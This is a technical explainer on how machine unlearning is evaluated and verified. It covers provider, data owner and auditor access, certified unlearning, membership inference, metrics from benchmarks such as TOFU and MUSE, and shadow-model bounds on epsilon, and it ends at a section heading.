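# Evaluating and verifying machine unlearning: who can check that a model has forgotten, and what access each check needs

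## The two roles and what each can see

Machine unlearning is the task of changing a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as if certain training data had never been used. The field was first motivated by privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act let people demand the erasure of their personal data, and a company that has trained a model on those data has to decide what erasure means for the model. Other motives now include copyright claims and the wish to remove faulty or harmful material. The obvious method is to train a new model without the data, but this takes about as much computation as the original training, and few companies can repeat it for every request. Some methods need less computation, but whether such a method works is a separate question from whether a company that promised to apply it did so.

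For example, a person uploads 200 photographs to a photo-sharing service. The company behind the service trains an image classifier, a model that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of categories, on 50,000 pictures, including those 200. The person later closes the account and asks the company to remove the photographs from the classifier as well. The company is the *provider*, which trained the model, runs it and will carry out the unlearning. The person is the *data owner*. An *auditor* is a third party that checks the provider's claim for data owners or for a regulator. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a very similar case, a 2023 contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in which 1,121 teams tried to remove some users' face photographs from a model that estimates age.

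### Why deleting the files is not enough

Deleting the 200 files from the company's servers doesn't change the classifier, which runs without them. Training starts with random values for the model's weights and works through the pictures in small batches. For each batch, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error on those pictures. After thirty passes over the data, each photograph has contributed to thirty updates, and each update has changed the starting point for all the later ones. The finished weights contain the combined result, with no record of which picture caused which change, so nobody can simply subtract the contribution of the 200 pictures.

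*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example. A linear model has one input per training example, and example 7 switches on only input 7. If all weights start at zero, training makes weight 7 non-zero if example 7 is in the data and otherwise leaves it at zero. Anyone who can read that weight can therefore tell whether the example was used. Erasing the stored copy of example 7 doesn't change the weight, and shrinking the weight almost to zero doesn't hide that the example was used, because any non-zero value reveals it.

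An image classifier's weights don't correspond neatly to pictures. Even so, *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) points out that an outsider who can only query a model can often recover information about a record that its owner has deleted from the training set.

### Three models, and two kinds of unlearning

D is the full set of 50,000 pictures. F, the *forget set*, is the 200 photographs, and the *retain set* is the other 49,800 pictures. The *original model* is trained on D. The *retrained model* is trained from scratch on the retain set alone and is the usual standard of comparison. The *unlearned model* is whatever model the provider presents after the deletion request.

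As Triantafillou and colleagues explain, training depends on a random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the batches, so two runs on the same pictures give slightly different weights. An evaluation should therefore compare the distribution of unlearned models that the provider's method could have produced with the distribution of retrained models that training from scratch could have produced.

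*Exact unlearning* makes the two distributions the same. Full retraining does this trivially. SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), one of the methods described in *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), takes less computation. The provider splits the training data into shards, trains a small model on each, and combines their predictions. To delete data, it then has to retrain only the models whose shards held that data. If there are ten shards and all 200 photographs are in one of them, the provider redoes about a tenth of the work. If it had scattered the photographs at random, each shard would hold about twenty, and it would have to retrain all ten models. Triantafillou and colleagues note this worst case, and add that such composite models may also perform less well than ordinary ones.

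*Approximate unlearning* starts from the original model and edits it. The provider may run training in reverse on the forget set to raise the error there, or continue ordinary training on the retain set, hoping the old influence fades. The NeurIPS contest allowed entrants roughly a fifth of the time that retraining would take. Xue and colleagues distinguish methods meant to produce weights close to those of a retrained model from methods meant only to match its behaviour on the forgotten data. This matters in the photograph case because a data owner who can only send pictures to the classifier can observe its behaviour but not its weights.

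### Certified unlearning

Since small differences in weights can still betray a deleted example, Guo and colleagues measured closeness by what an observer could tell from the model. Their original definition covers the removal of one example. Sarmasarkar and colleagues use a later form that covers any forget set. Let U be the model that the unlearning algorithm produces, and R a model that some reference algorithm produces from the retain set alone. The unlearning algorithm is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every forget set F and every set S of possible models, both of these hold:

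Pr(U ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(R ∈ S) + δ

Pr(R ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(U ∈ S) + δ

The probabilities run over the random choices in training and unlearning. The set S stands for any property an observer might look for, such as "assigns photograph 12 to its correct category with more than 99% confidence". ε (epsilon) limits how much more common such a property may be among unlearned models than among reference models, or the reverse. With ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so a property that 40% of reference models have can occur in at most 44.2% of unlearned ones, leaving δ aside. With ε = 3, the factor is about 20, so the limit is loose. δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the limit on the ratio fails. When both are zero and the reference is ordinary retraining, the definition reduces to exact unlearning.

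The phrase "for every forget set" matters because a guarantee that is strict for each record can be meaningless for the whole request. Suppose a provider removes the 200 photographs one at a time, with a guarantee of ε = 0.1 for each. In the worst case, the bounds add up to ε = 20 for the whole request. The corresponding factor, e^20, is about 485 million, which is too loose to be useful.

Guo and colleagues also connect their definition to *differential privacy*, a property of training algorithms under which no single example can change the distribution of trained models by more than a factor of e^ε. If the company had trained its classifier this way, it could leave the model unchanged when asked to delete one photograph and still meet the definition, because the model never depended much on that photograph. However, training this way usually makes a model markedly less accurate.

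Most providers still cannot use certified unlearning, because most of the proofs require a convex loss (roughly, an error surface with a single valley), and the losses of modern image classifiers are not convex. Sarmasarkar and colleagues count only a handful of methods with guarantees for non-convex losses. The company in the example will most likely use an approximate method with no known ε.

A certificate also describes an algorithm, but the data owner deals with a single model, whose weights don't show which procedure produced them. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) concludes that even a provider that retrains a large language model from scratch cannot demonstrate to an outsider, by retraining alone, that it has unlearned anything.

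### Membership inference and the two errors of a test

Without a certificate, an outsider has to look for traces of the deleted data in the model's behaviour. *Membership inference* uses that behaviour to make a statistical guess about whether a given example was in the training data. It relies on the tendency of many models to be more confident, and more often right, on pictures they trained on than on new ones. In one version, the tester trains a second, small model to distinguish the two kinds of response, then uses it to classify the first model's responses to the 200 photographs.

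How well this test works depends heavily on the task. In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran such a test on original and retrained models, scoring it on a scale where 50 means guessing and 100 means perfect separation. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten categories, the test scored 72.6 against the original model and 49.0 against the retrained one. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the scores were 50.6 and 50.2. Digits are easy to classify, so a good model predicts new ones with as much confidence as those it trained on. On MNIST, a tester would therefore find "no sign of membership" even in a model that had unlearned nothing.

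Any test of this kind can go wrong in two ways. Zhang and colleagues start from the hypothesis that the provider has unlearned the data. Rejecting this hypothesis when the provider did unlearn the data is a false accusation, or type I error, and its probability is α. Failing to reject it when the data are still in the model is a missed failure, or type II error, and its probability is β. A data owner can always lower one probability by accepting a higher value for the other. For example, demanding overwhelming evidence before complaining protects an honest provider but also makes it easier for a dishonest one to escape detection. In their experiments with planted data, Zhang and colleagues set α at one in a thousand.

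Certified unlearning limits how far a tester can push both errors down at once. Suppose a tester receives one model and must decide whether it came from retraining or from the unlearning algorithm. Let α be the rate at which the test wrongly flags retrained models, and β the rate at which it lets unlearned models pass as retrained. Triantafillou and colleagues, adapting a result from differential privacy, show that an (ε, δ) guarantee relative to retraining forces

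α + e^ε · β ≥ 1 − δ and β + e^ε · α ≥ 1 − δ

for every possible test, however much computing power stands behind it. Take δ = 0 and a tester who accepts a false-accusation rate of 5%. If ε = 0.1, the test can flag at most about 5.5% of unlearned models, hardly better than picking at random. If ε = 3, it might flag as many as 95%.

The inequalities also imply that a test can have low rates of both errors only if ε is large, so a successful test is evidence of a large ε. An unsuccessful test is much harder to interpret, because it may mean that little is left to find or that the test was poor. For this reason, Triantafillou and colleagues try many decision rules on each example and keep the one that best separates the two groups of models.

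### Evaluation and verification

A provider and a data owner may run the same membership test on the same 200 photographs and be doing different things. Zhang and colleagues describe the difference in their discussion of related work, where they set aside several common measures, including accuracy on the forgotten data, the time a model needs to relearn that data, and membership inference. A data owner would need a retrained model to compare the results with, and doesn't have one. Zhang and colleagues consider it more important that the measures don't account for a provider that cheats.

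An appendix to the same paper distinguishes evaluation from verification. In *evaluation*, an honest provider compares candidate unlearning methods to choose the best one. In *verification*, a data owner or third party checks whether unlearning took effect. Zhang and colleagues say that earlier work may have confused the two, as some surveys do. They regard access as the clearest difference, since the evaluator has both models and the whole dataset, while the verifier has only a limited view of the models and data.

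They classify membership inference as evaluation because it can require knowledge of the model's design, extra data of the same kind, and computing power close to the provider's. But they concede that a powerful third party could run it, and they test their own methods against it. The technique alone therefore doesn't determine whether a check is evaluation or verification. The distinction combines three things that are better considered separately: what question the check is meant to answer, how much the checker trusts the provider, and what access the checker has.

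An evaluator wants to know which unlearning method works best. An engineer at the company picks trial forget sets, runs several methods on them, and retrains the model without that data for comparison. The engineer then ranks the methods by how closely they match the retrained model, how much accuracy they preserve and how long they take. A verifier wants to know whether the company removed these 200 photographs. A good ranking doesn't answer that, even if everybody is honest, because a method that does well on average may still leave clear traces of some photographs. Triantafillou and colleagues found that two algorithms with similar overall scores could behave very differently on individual examples in the forget set.

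An engineer comparing methods has no reason to fake the runs, but a company answering a deletion request may, because unlearning takes computing time and can make the model worse. Zhang and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier without a random tenth of its training data, and its score on new pictures fell from 85.3 to 83.1 out of 100. When the deleted data was spread unevenly across the categories, the score fell from 85.4 to 65.2. If the request covered only 200 of 50,000 pictures, the loss would probably be negligible, and the company would be more likely to cheat to save computing time. Verification has to allow for a company that did nothing, or that did something designed to look right. Zhang and colleagues show that a dishonest provider can pass existing checks.

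Zhang and colleagues give access the most weight of the three parts, but it varies independently of the other two. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) describes a verifier that has the original and unlearned models, the forget set, an equally large sample of retained data, and a further set of reference examples. The verifier can see the intermediate results as each model processes a picture, but it cannot read weights, gradients (the directions in which training would move the weights) or training logs. Despite this much access, this is still verification, because the question concerns one deletion and the provider may be lying. The check still requires some trust, since Zhou and colleagues assume that the software displaying the intermediate results reports them faithfully.

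The opposite combination also occurs. Sarmasarkar and colleagues call their procedure an auditor, but it repeatedly runs the training and unlearning algorithms on chosen inputs to put a lower bound on the algorithm's ε. The result applies to the method as the tester ran it and can't be used to determine whether a company applied that method to a particular person's photographs. The procedure is therefore evaluation by the first two criteria. A party's role depends on the question and the trust involved, while its access determines which checks it can carry out.

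### What each party holds

Writers on AI audits usually sort access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, but they define these terms differently. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), grey-box access means a partial view of a model's inner workings, such as its neuron activations, and white-box access means a full view, including weights and gradients. Information about how the developer built and deployed the system is a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) likewise counts log-probabilities and activations as grey-box. By contrast, *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses grey-box only for access to the logs and settings of a deployed system, without any view of the model's internals, and includes the training data in white-box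 access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes white-box access as typically excluding the training data.

That kind of ambiguity is serious for unlearning, where the dispute is about particular training data. The table therefore lists what a party might hold, using the photograph case as an example.

| What the check uses | Provider | Data owner | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
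| Outputs only (the category chosen) | Yes | Yes, while the service accepts queries | Yes; the practical minimum |
| Output probabilities (the confidence in each category) | Yes | Only if the service displays them | If the service displays them or the provider agrees |
| Snapshots before and after | Yes, if it kept the original model | No models; at most saved responses from before the request | Only if the provider kept both and hands them over |
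| Internal access (weights, gradients, activations) | Yes | No | By agreement, often partial |
| The data | Forget set and retain set | The 200 photographs, and any similar ones never uploaded | Forget set from the owner; retained data only from the provider |
| Procedure access (rerunning training and unlearning, or reading their records) | Yes | Normally none, unless the provider issues a record | By agreement |

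The entries describe the usual case. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* defines access by what an investigator can obtain, because the same party may have different access in different incidents. Xue and colleagues note that a data owner may also act as auditor.

The data owner can see little, but what they can see is of some use. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the original classifier scored 100% on the data due for deletion. A retrained one scored 83.6%, because it had learned the categories from other pictures. If the company's classifier behaved similarly, the original would label all 200 photographs correctly and a retrained one about 167. An owner who counted 170 correct answers after deletion would not know, without a retrained model, that about 167 was the figure to expect. They could estimate it from photographs never used in training, since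 the retrained classifier scored almost the same on new pictures, 83.1%. This assumes that the unseen examples represent how the model should behave on the deleted ones, as *Deletion You Can Check* (2026), a proposal for auditing unlearning in language models, makes explicit. Holiday pictures, for example, would be a poor comparison for studio portraits.

The checks an owner can run also depend on when they start collecting evidence. Xue and colleagues separate membership inference, which needs only the unlearned model, from methods that compare responses before and after unlearning and so need both models. An owner who sends the 200 photographs to the classifier and saves its answers before making the request has at least a record of the earlier behaviour. An owner who first tries this a week after the request may find that the original model is no longer public, and will depend on the provider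 for any copy.

Most of what the auditor's column lists also depends on the provider. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a study of outside assessment at leading AI companies, developers still decide what access third parties get to their systems, and often allow only queries. How much this limits an auditor depends on what the provider might be doing. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied three resources in simulated audits: the depth of access to a model, the number of queries, and the size of the auditor's own analysis model. None of their tasks was unlearning, but two resemble the situations of an auditor facing an honest company and one facing a dishonest company. When the auditor had to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups, more queries and more computing capacity helped more than deeper access. When the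 auditor had to detect a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another, access to the model's internals was decisive.

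## Comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one

A provider usually evaluates an unlearning method by measuring how much the unlearned model differs from a retrained one. In the photograph case, an engineer retrains the classifier without the 200 photographs, applies the unlearning method to the original classifier and compares the two resulting models. This requires all the data and a full training run, so normally only the provider, or a researcher who has trained a model for the purpose, can do it.

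### Accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets

The cheapest measure is accuracy on three sets of pictures: the forget set, the retain set and a test set that neither model trained on. Zhang and colleagues report all three for their CIFAR-10 classifier, a convolutional network, and the version retrained without a random tenth of the data. They used the macro F1 score. For each category, it combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of the category's pictures that the model found, and it then averages the ten results. Over five runs, the mean scores were:

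| Model | Forget set | Retain set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 100 | 85.3 |
| Retrained | 83.6 | 100 | 83.1 |

A score near 84 on the forget set is therefore consistent with complete forgetting, while a score of 95 would suggest that much of the set's influence remained. A score of 0 would also be abnormal. Random guessing among ten categories gets about one picture in ten right, so a classifier that still works on new pictures can misclassify every picture in the forget set only if its weights contain information that distinguishes those pictures from others.

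The right score depends on the forget set. When Zhang and colleagues drew the deleted tenth unevenly from the categories, the retrained model scored only 24.3 on the forget set, against 65.2 on the test set, presumably because it had few examples left of some categories. A score of 84 would be a sign of failure here. A data owner without the retrained model can't know the right score, and could estimate 65 from unseen photographs when the true figure is 24.

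Two models can also have the same accuracy but label many examples differently. If each gets 84% of the forget set right, they may disagree on up to 32% of the pictures. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) defines a stricter property, consistency, which requires the unlearned and retrained models to give every example the same label. Even then, the two may differ in confidence, which many membership inference tests use. On easy tasks, accuracy differs little even between the original and retrained models. On MNIST, the original model scored 99.5% on the forget set and the retrained one 96.4%.

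### Relearning time

An unlearned model may mislabel the images in the forget set even though a small change to its weights would make it label them correctly. To detect this, an engineer can train both the unlearned and the retrained model on the forget set and count how many passes each needs to reach a chosen accuracy. If the retrained model needs ten passes and the unlearned one needs two, the unlearned weights probably still held much of what the model had learned from those images. The retrained model is needed as a control because any good classifier quickly learns more images of familiar categories.

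A variant fixes the amount of extra training and compares the gains. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, a project that brings unlearning methods and metrics for language models into one code library, use the ratio

r = (gain of the retrained model) / (gain of the unlearned model)

where the gain is the change in some score for knowledge of the forget set. If the retrained model rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and the unlearned one from 0.1 to 0.5, r is 0.5, which means that the unlearned model recovered twice as much in the same time. Dorna and colleagues cap the ratio at 1, so a model that relearns more slowly than the retrained one gets full marks. That can be too generous, since an unlearning method that damages a model may slow down all its learning, whether or not the old data have gone. The outcome also depends on the learning rate and on how long the extra training lasts.

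### Distances between outputs and between weights

A finer comparison uses the models' full outputs. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, define the distance between an unlearned model u and a retrained model r, over m test inputs, as

d(u, r) = (1/m) · Σ ‖Pred(u, xᵢ) − Pred(r, xᵢ)‖²

Suppose there are three categories, and for one picture the unlearned model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the retrained model gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Both models choose the same label, so their accuracy on this picture is the same. The squared differences are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, so the picture adds 0.06 to the sum. The choice of inputs matters because an average over 10,000 test pictures can hide a large difference on 200 forgotten ones.

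Xu and colleagues note that similar outputs don't guarantee similar parameters, so the engineer could also subtract one model's weights from the other's. However, the distance between two sets of weights is hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues point out that a model with more weights than it needs can change in many directions with almost no effect on its predictions, so a large distance may be harmless. A small distance can still reveal a deleted example, as in Guo and colleagues' linear model.

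### The reference model in TOFU and MUSE

Few researchers can retrain a large language model from scratch. Benchmarks therefore use finetuning, a short further round of training on an existing model, to add the data that will later be forgotten. Producing the reference model then takes only another finetuning run.

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, used GPT-4 to write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, so that no existing model could have read about them. They finetuned one copy of a language model on all 200 authors, which gave the original model. Other copies, finetuned without 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, served as retrained models. For each question q about a forgotten author, they computed a *truth ratio*:

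R = mean over wrong answers w of P(w | q)^(1/|w|), divided by P(c | q)^(1/|c|)

Here c is a paraphrase of the correct answer, each w is one of five wrong answers in the same style, and |w| and |c| are the answers' lengths in tokens (words or pieces of words). The exponents keep long answers from scoring lower just because they are long. Carmen Montenegro, an author in the dataset, writes historical fiction. If a model gives the paraphrased correct answer an adjusted probability of 0.6, and wrong answers such as "romance" an average of 0.3, the ratio is 0.5. A model that was never trained on the author has little basis for giving the correct answer a higher probability, so its ratios tend to be higher. Maini and colleagues used a paraphrase because finetuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data.

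The benchmark's *forget quality* compares the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models over the whole forget set. Let F_u(x) be the share of questions on which the unlearned model's ratio is at most x, and F_r(x) the same for the retrained model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes the largest gap between the two curves,

D = maxₓ |F_u(x) − F_r(x)|

and converts it into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Forget quality is this p-value, so a high value is good. For a model finetuned on everything and a retrained one, compared on the 20 forgotten authors, it was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. None of the four unlearning methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached 0.05 when forgetting two authors. With more authors to forget, some did reach high values, but the models became unusable. A high p-value also means only that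 the test found no difference, and with two authors it has just 40 questions to work with.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used real text, with separate tests for BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It measured how closely a model's continuations of forgotten passages matched the originals, and its answers to questions matched the correct ones. Both scores use ROUGE, a measure of word overlap. On the news articles, the original model scored 58.4 for continuations and 63.9 for answers. The retrained model still scored 20.8 and 33.1, since some overlap arises without any memory of the text. Two unlearning methods brought both scores down to 0. Lower scores rank as better in the benchmark, although 0 is as abnormal here as it would be on CIFAR-10.

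MUSE's measure of *privacy leakage* does penalise such overshooting. It relies on a membership inference score called Min-K% Prob, which looks at the least likely tokens in a passage. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen forgotten passage gets a less familiar score than a randomly chosen held-out passage, one that the model never trained on. Then

PrivLeak = (AUC_unlearned − AUC_retrained) / AUC_retrained

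On the news articles, the original model's AUC was close to 0, because the passages to be forgotten almost always looked more familiar. The retrained model's AUC was 0.47, close to a coin toss, so the original model's leakage was −99.8%. One method, which combined a penalty on the forget set with further training on the retain set, scored +105.8%, or an AUC of about 0.97. Its forgotten passages looked so unfamiliar that an observer could pick them out as easily as before. The method with leakage closest to zero (+5.2%) also reduced the model's score on questions about retained articles from 55.2 to 0.

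More recent methods do better on this measure. *GROM* (2026) reports a leakage of −3.8% on the news articles. *EvoMU* (2026) warns that Min-K% Prob can vary widely between random samples of the data, so it is less clear how meaningful a few percentage points are.

### Tests of the metrics themselves

Dorna and colleagues tested twelve metrics on TOFU with a one-billion-parameter language model. They finetuned 30 models on the facts to be forgotten, presented in various forms, and 30 on similar material without those facts. A metric's *faithfulness* is the chance that it gives a higher knowledge score to a random model from the first group than to a random model from the second. They then took about 400 unlearned models and, for each metric, kept those that were still useful and whose score on that metric indicated forgetting. They quantized these models, a routine way to save memory by storing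 weights at lower precision, and separately trained them on the forget set again, which is called relearning. If a metric is robust, its knowledge score should not jump back up after quantization, and should not rise faster during relearning than it does for a retrained model.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
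| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer a model must be given before it completes the rest correctly, ranked best overall. According to *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), another evaluation framework also used it as its core metric. The membership inference scores separated the two groups well but held up poorly under quantization, which is a problem for MUSE's leakage measure. These rankings may not carry over to other kinds of model. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) repeated the comparison with 13 metrics on a model that handles both images and text. BLEU, another count of overlapping words, ranked first there and a version of ROUGE second, whereas ROUGE had ranked eighth of twelve in the earlier study.

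The faithfulness test is also limited because all 60 of its models went through ordinary finetuning, so a high score doesn't show that a metric will work on a model that an unlearning method has altered. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found a case where the truth ratio, the most faithful of the twelve metrics, was badly misleading. They tried to remove two TOFU authors from a model by running training in reverse. Forget quality, which they report as a logarithm with 0 as the best value, improved from −20.73 to −5.03, yet the model still reproduced answers about those authors word for word. The unlearning had brought the probabilities of the paraphrases closer to the retrained model's, but the original wording remained highly likely. When Cho and colleagues computed forget quality with the original wording, it fell to −31.05.

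They propose a measure, FADE, that doesn't depend on a fixed list of answers. It samples 100 answers per question from each model and checks how probable the other model finds them:

FADE = E_r[log(P_r(x) / P_u(x))] + E_u[log(P_u(x) / P_r(x))]

E_r is the average over answers sampled from the retrained model, and E_u is the average over answers sampled from the unlearned one. P_r and P_u are the probabilities that the two models give to an answer x. None of the five methods tested on TOFU came near the value that Cho and colleagues measured between retrained models, and two moved further away as unlearning went on. When asked about the profession of a forgotten author's father, a retrained model gave answers that included videographer and dermatologist. One unlearned model repeated the word "narratives", and another sometimes replied that the subject was beyond its understanding.

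Whether a refusal is a failure depends on the purpose of the unlearning. A company that only wants to keep the information from users may prefer a refusal to a made-up dermatologist. But a model that has never seen the author would be unlikely to refuse, so a refusal can reveal that someone had the data removed. Cho and colleagues found the same problem with image generators. After one method removed Monet's style, a classifier failed to recognise it in 99% of the pictures, but the distance from a retrained model rose from 84.4 to 334.7. Retrained models produced pictures in a consistent but wrong style when given Monet's name, while the unlearned model's pictures had hardly any style.

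Even reliable metrics must be combined sensibly. Dorna and colleagues ranked eight unlearning methods by a composite of forgetting, privacy and usefulness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The retrained model itself scored only 0.58, because it got 0.31 for forgetting. The method GradDiff got 0.97 for forgetting and 0.003 for privacy. Going further than the retrained model, which is the target, raises a method's forgetting score but lowers its privacy score.

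### Why one retrained model is not enough

Training is random, so retrained models differ from one another. Cho and colleagues finetuned three retrained models that differed only in their random seeds. When asked about the profession of the same author's father, the models gave the answer "a professional videographer" probabilities of about 30%, 6% and 0.2%. An evaluator with only the first model might count an unlearned model that gave this answer a probability of 0.2% as a failure, even though the third retrained model did the same. Cho and colleagues therefore use the distance between retrained models as the baseline for the unlearned ones.

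The original model varies as well, and this often matters more. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained image classifiers with 75 different seeds and ran each unlearning method ten times on every one. Many evaluations instead train one original model and repeat only the unlearning. If an evaluator trains I original models and runs the unlearning J times on each, the variance of the average result is

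(1/I) · (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J)

where σ²_train is the variance that comes from training the original model and σ²_unlearn the variance that comes from the unlearning run. For one method, UNSIR, the average variances in forget-set accuracy were 38.6 and 22.9, in squared percentage points. Ten unlearning runs on a single original model give a standard error of 6.4 points, and no number of further runs can bring it below 6.2. One run on each of ten original models gives 2.5. Some methods involve no randomness of their own and return the same result every time, which can make them look perfectly stable. With one such method, forget-set accuracy had a standard deviation of about 21 points across original models.

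Training usually costs more than unlearning, so it can make sense to run the unlearning several times on each model. Lanyon and colleagues show that the best number of runs is about

J = √((σ²_unlearn / σ²_train) · (cost of training / cost of unlearning))

If the two variances are equal and training takes 16 times as much compute as unlearning, the evaluator should make four unlearning runs per model and use the remaining compute to train more models. This is feasible for small language models. Lanyon and colleagues finetuned a billion-parameter model on TOFU in about ten minutes.

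When a model learns different datasets one after another, their order also affects the result of unlearning, and using more seeds doesn't solve this problem. Yu and colleagues finetuned language models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then applied the same unlearning to one of the datasets. The results diverged within a few steps. Unlearning was generally slowest when the model had learned the forget set last, and the loss of accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems differed by more than 20% between orders.

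For a simplified linear model, reverse training on the forget set provably drives apart the predictions of two models that learned the same data in different orders, and the gap grows exponentially with the number of steps. Two models that are far from each other can't both be close to the same retrained model, so after enough steps at least one must be far from it. The proof doesn't cover methods that also use the retain set. For methods that use only the forget set, a good result on an evaluator's test model may not carry over to a deployed model that learned the same data in another order.

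### When retraining costs too much

Researchers usually get around the difficulty of retraining by using finetuning benchmarks, but these only cover data that a model learned late and briefly. They don't cover a person whose web page was in the original training data of a large language model, and nobody will retrain that model for comparison. Maini and colleagues also ruled out the NeurIPS contest's approach for language models, because it requires more than 500 copies of a model. In federated learning, where the training data stay on users' devices, Xu and colleagues note that the provider may be unable to retrain at all.

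An evaluator who has no retrained model can sometimes assume what its score would be. In MUSE, the retrained model's AUC is generally near 0.5, so 0.5 is a natural guess. The guess fails if the forgotten and held-out passages differ in some other way, such as topic or date. If the true value were 0.7, a perfectly unlearned model would also have an AUC of 0.7, and the evaluator would wrongly report a leakage of 40%. Lee and colleagues mention this kind of bias. Dorna and colleagues were more cautious. They tuned each method's settings using only forgetting and usefulness, and left out the privacy metrics, which need a retrained model.

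A newer proposal, *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026), compares the original and unlearned models directly, so it needs no retrained model. For each answer, it subtracts the log-probability under the unlearned model from that under the original and averages the difference over the answer's tokens. It then tests how well this number separates the forget set from the retain set, which serves as the control. A clear separation shows that unlearning changed the model's behaviour mainly on the forget set. It doesn't show that the change was the right size, since GradDiff passes the test even though it overshoots badly in Dorna and colleagues' ranking.

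Tiwary and colleagues also train models to increase the separation where it is too small. They then generate answers with the original model and discard any that the statistic flags. On their measures of forgetting and leakage, the answers users receive are close to a retrained model's, but the provider is still running the original model, whose weights retain the influence of the deleted data.

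## Measuring an unlearning algorithm by running it many times

An engineer who can train many models can separate the leftover influence of deleted data from random differences between models. For photograph 12 in the running example, the engineer trains 100 classifiers with the photograph and applies the unlearning method to each, then trains another 100 without it. If the first group tends to be more confident in the photograph's correct category than the second, the method has not removed all of the photograph's influence. The less the two groups' confidence scores overlap, the more influence remains. This is still membership inference, but it tests the algorithm rather than a single model.

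### A separate test for each example

Simple membership tests apply one threshold, such as 95% confidence, to every example. This works badly because some pictures are easier to classify than others. A model may be 99% confident about a clear photograph of a dog that it never trained on, while 70% confidence on a blurred one might be a sign of training.

*Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) describes how to test each example separately. The tester trains many *shadow models*, which stand in for the model under test. Some train on the example and then unlearn it, and the others never use it. The tester records each model's score for the example, fits a normal distribution to each group of scores, and compares the two at the score s that the real model gives:

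Λ = N(s; μ_in, σ_in) / N(s; μ_out, σ_out)

N is the height of the normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Suppose the scores average 3 after unlearning and 1 in models that never used the picture, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A score of 2.8 then gives a likelihood ratio of about 5, which is evidence that the picture was in the training data.

Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, credit Hayes and colleagues with the first such test for unlearning, U-LiRA, in 2024. It compares unlearned models with retrained ones. The NeurIPS contest also worked example by example, estimating ε separately for each forgotten photograph.

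*A Cryptographic Framework for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, by tanyamatanda, summarises how Tu and colleagues turned the test into a cryptographic game. A referee randomly splits some data into two equal groups, trains a model on one group and the retain set, runs the unlearning algorithm on that group, and asks the tester which group it was. The referee then swaps the groups and repeats the game. With full retraining, neither group affects the final model, so a tester's bias towards one group helps in one round and hurts equally in the other. Retraining therefore gives the tester no advantage, which an ordinary membership test on a single split doesn't guarantee.

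### From error rates to ε

Suppose a test flags 60% of the models that trained on photograph 12 and unlearned it, and 1% of the retrained models. In the earlier notation, β is 0.40 and α is 0.01. If the algorithm is certified with δ = 0, then

0.60 ≤ e^ε · 0.01

so ε is at least ln 60, or about 4.1. The inequality in the other direction, 0.99 ≤ e^ε · 0.40, gives only 0.9, and the tester keeps the larger value. A low false-positive rate matters a great deal here. If the same test also flagged 40% of the retrained models, it would show only that ε is at least 0.4.

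These figures do not include sampling error. With 100 models in each group, the 1% would be a single model, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 4.7%. Using 95% confidence limits for both error rates lowers the bound from 4.1 to about 2.4 with 100 models in each group, or to about 3.5 with 1,000.

The bound also depends on what the second group contains. Some tests compare two groups of unlearned models, one that unlearned the photograph and one that never used it but unlearned something else. Each group may differ from the reference models by a factor of e^ε, and in opposite directions. As Sarmasarkar and colleagues show, two unlearned models U₁ and U₂ with the same reference model R therefore satisfy

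Pr(U₁ ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(R ∈ S) ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr(U₂ ∈ S)

for any property S. In such a test, the same 60% and 1% show that 2ε is at least 4.1, so ε is at least about 2.05.

### Which examples to test

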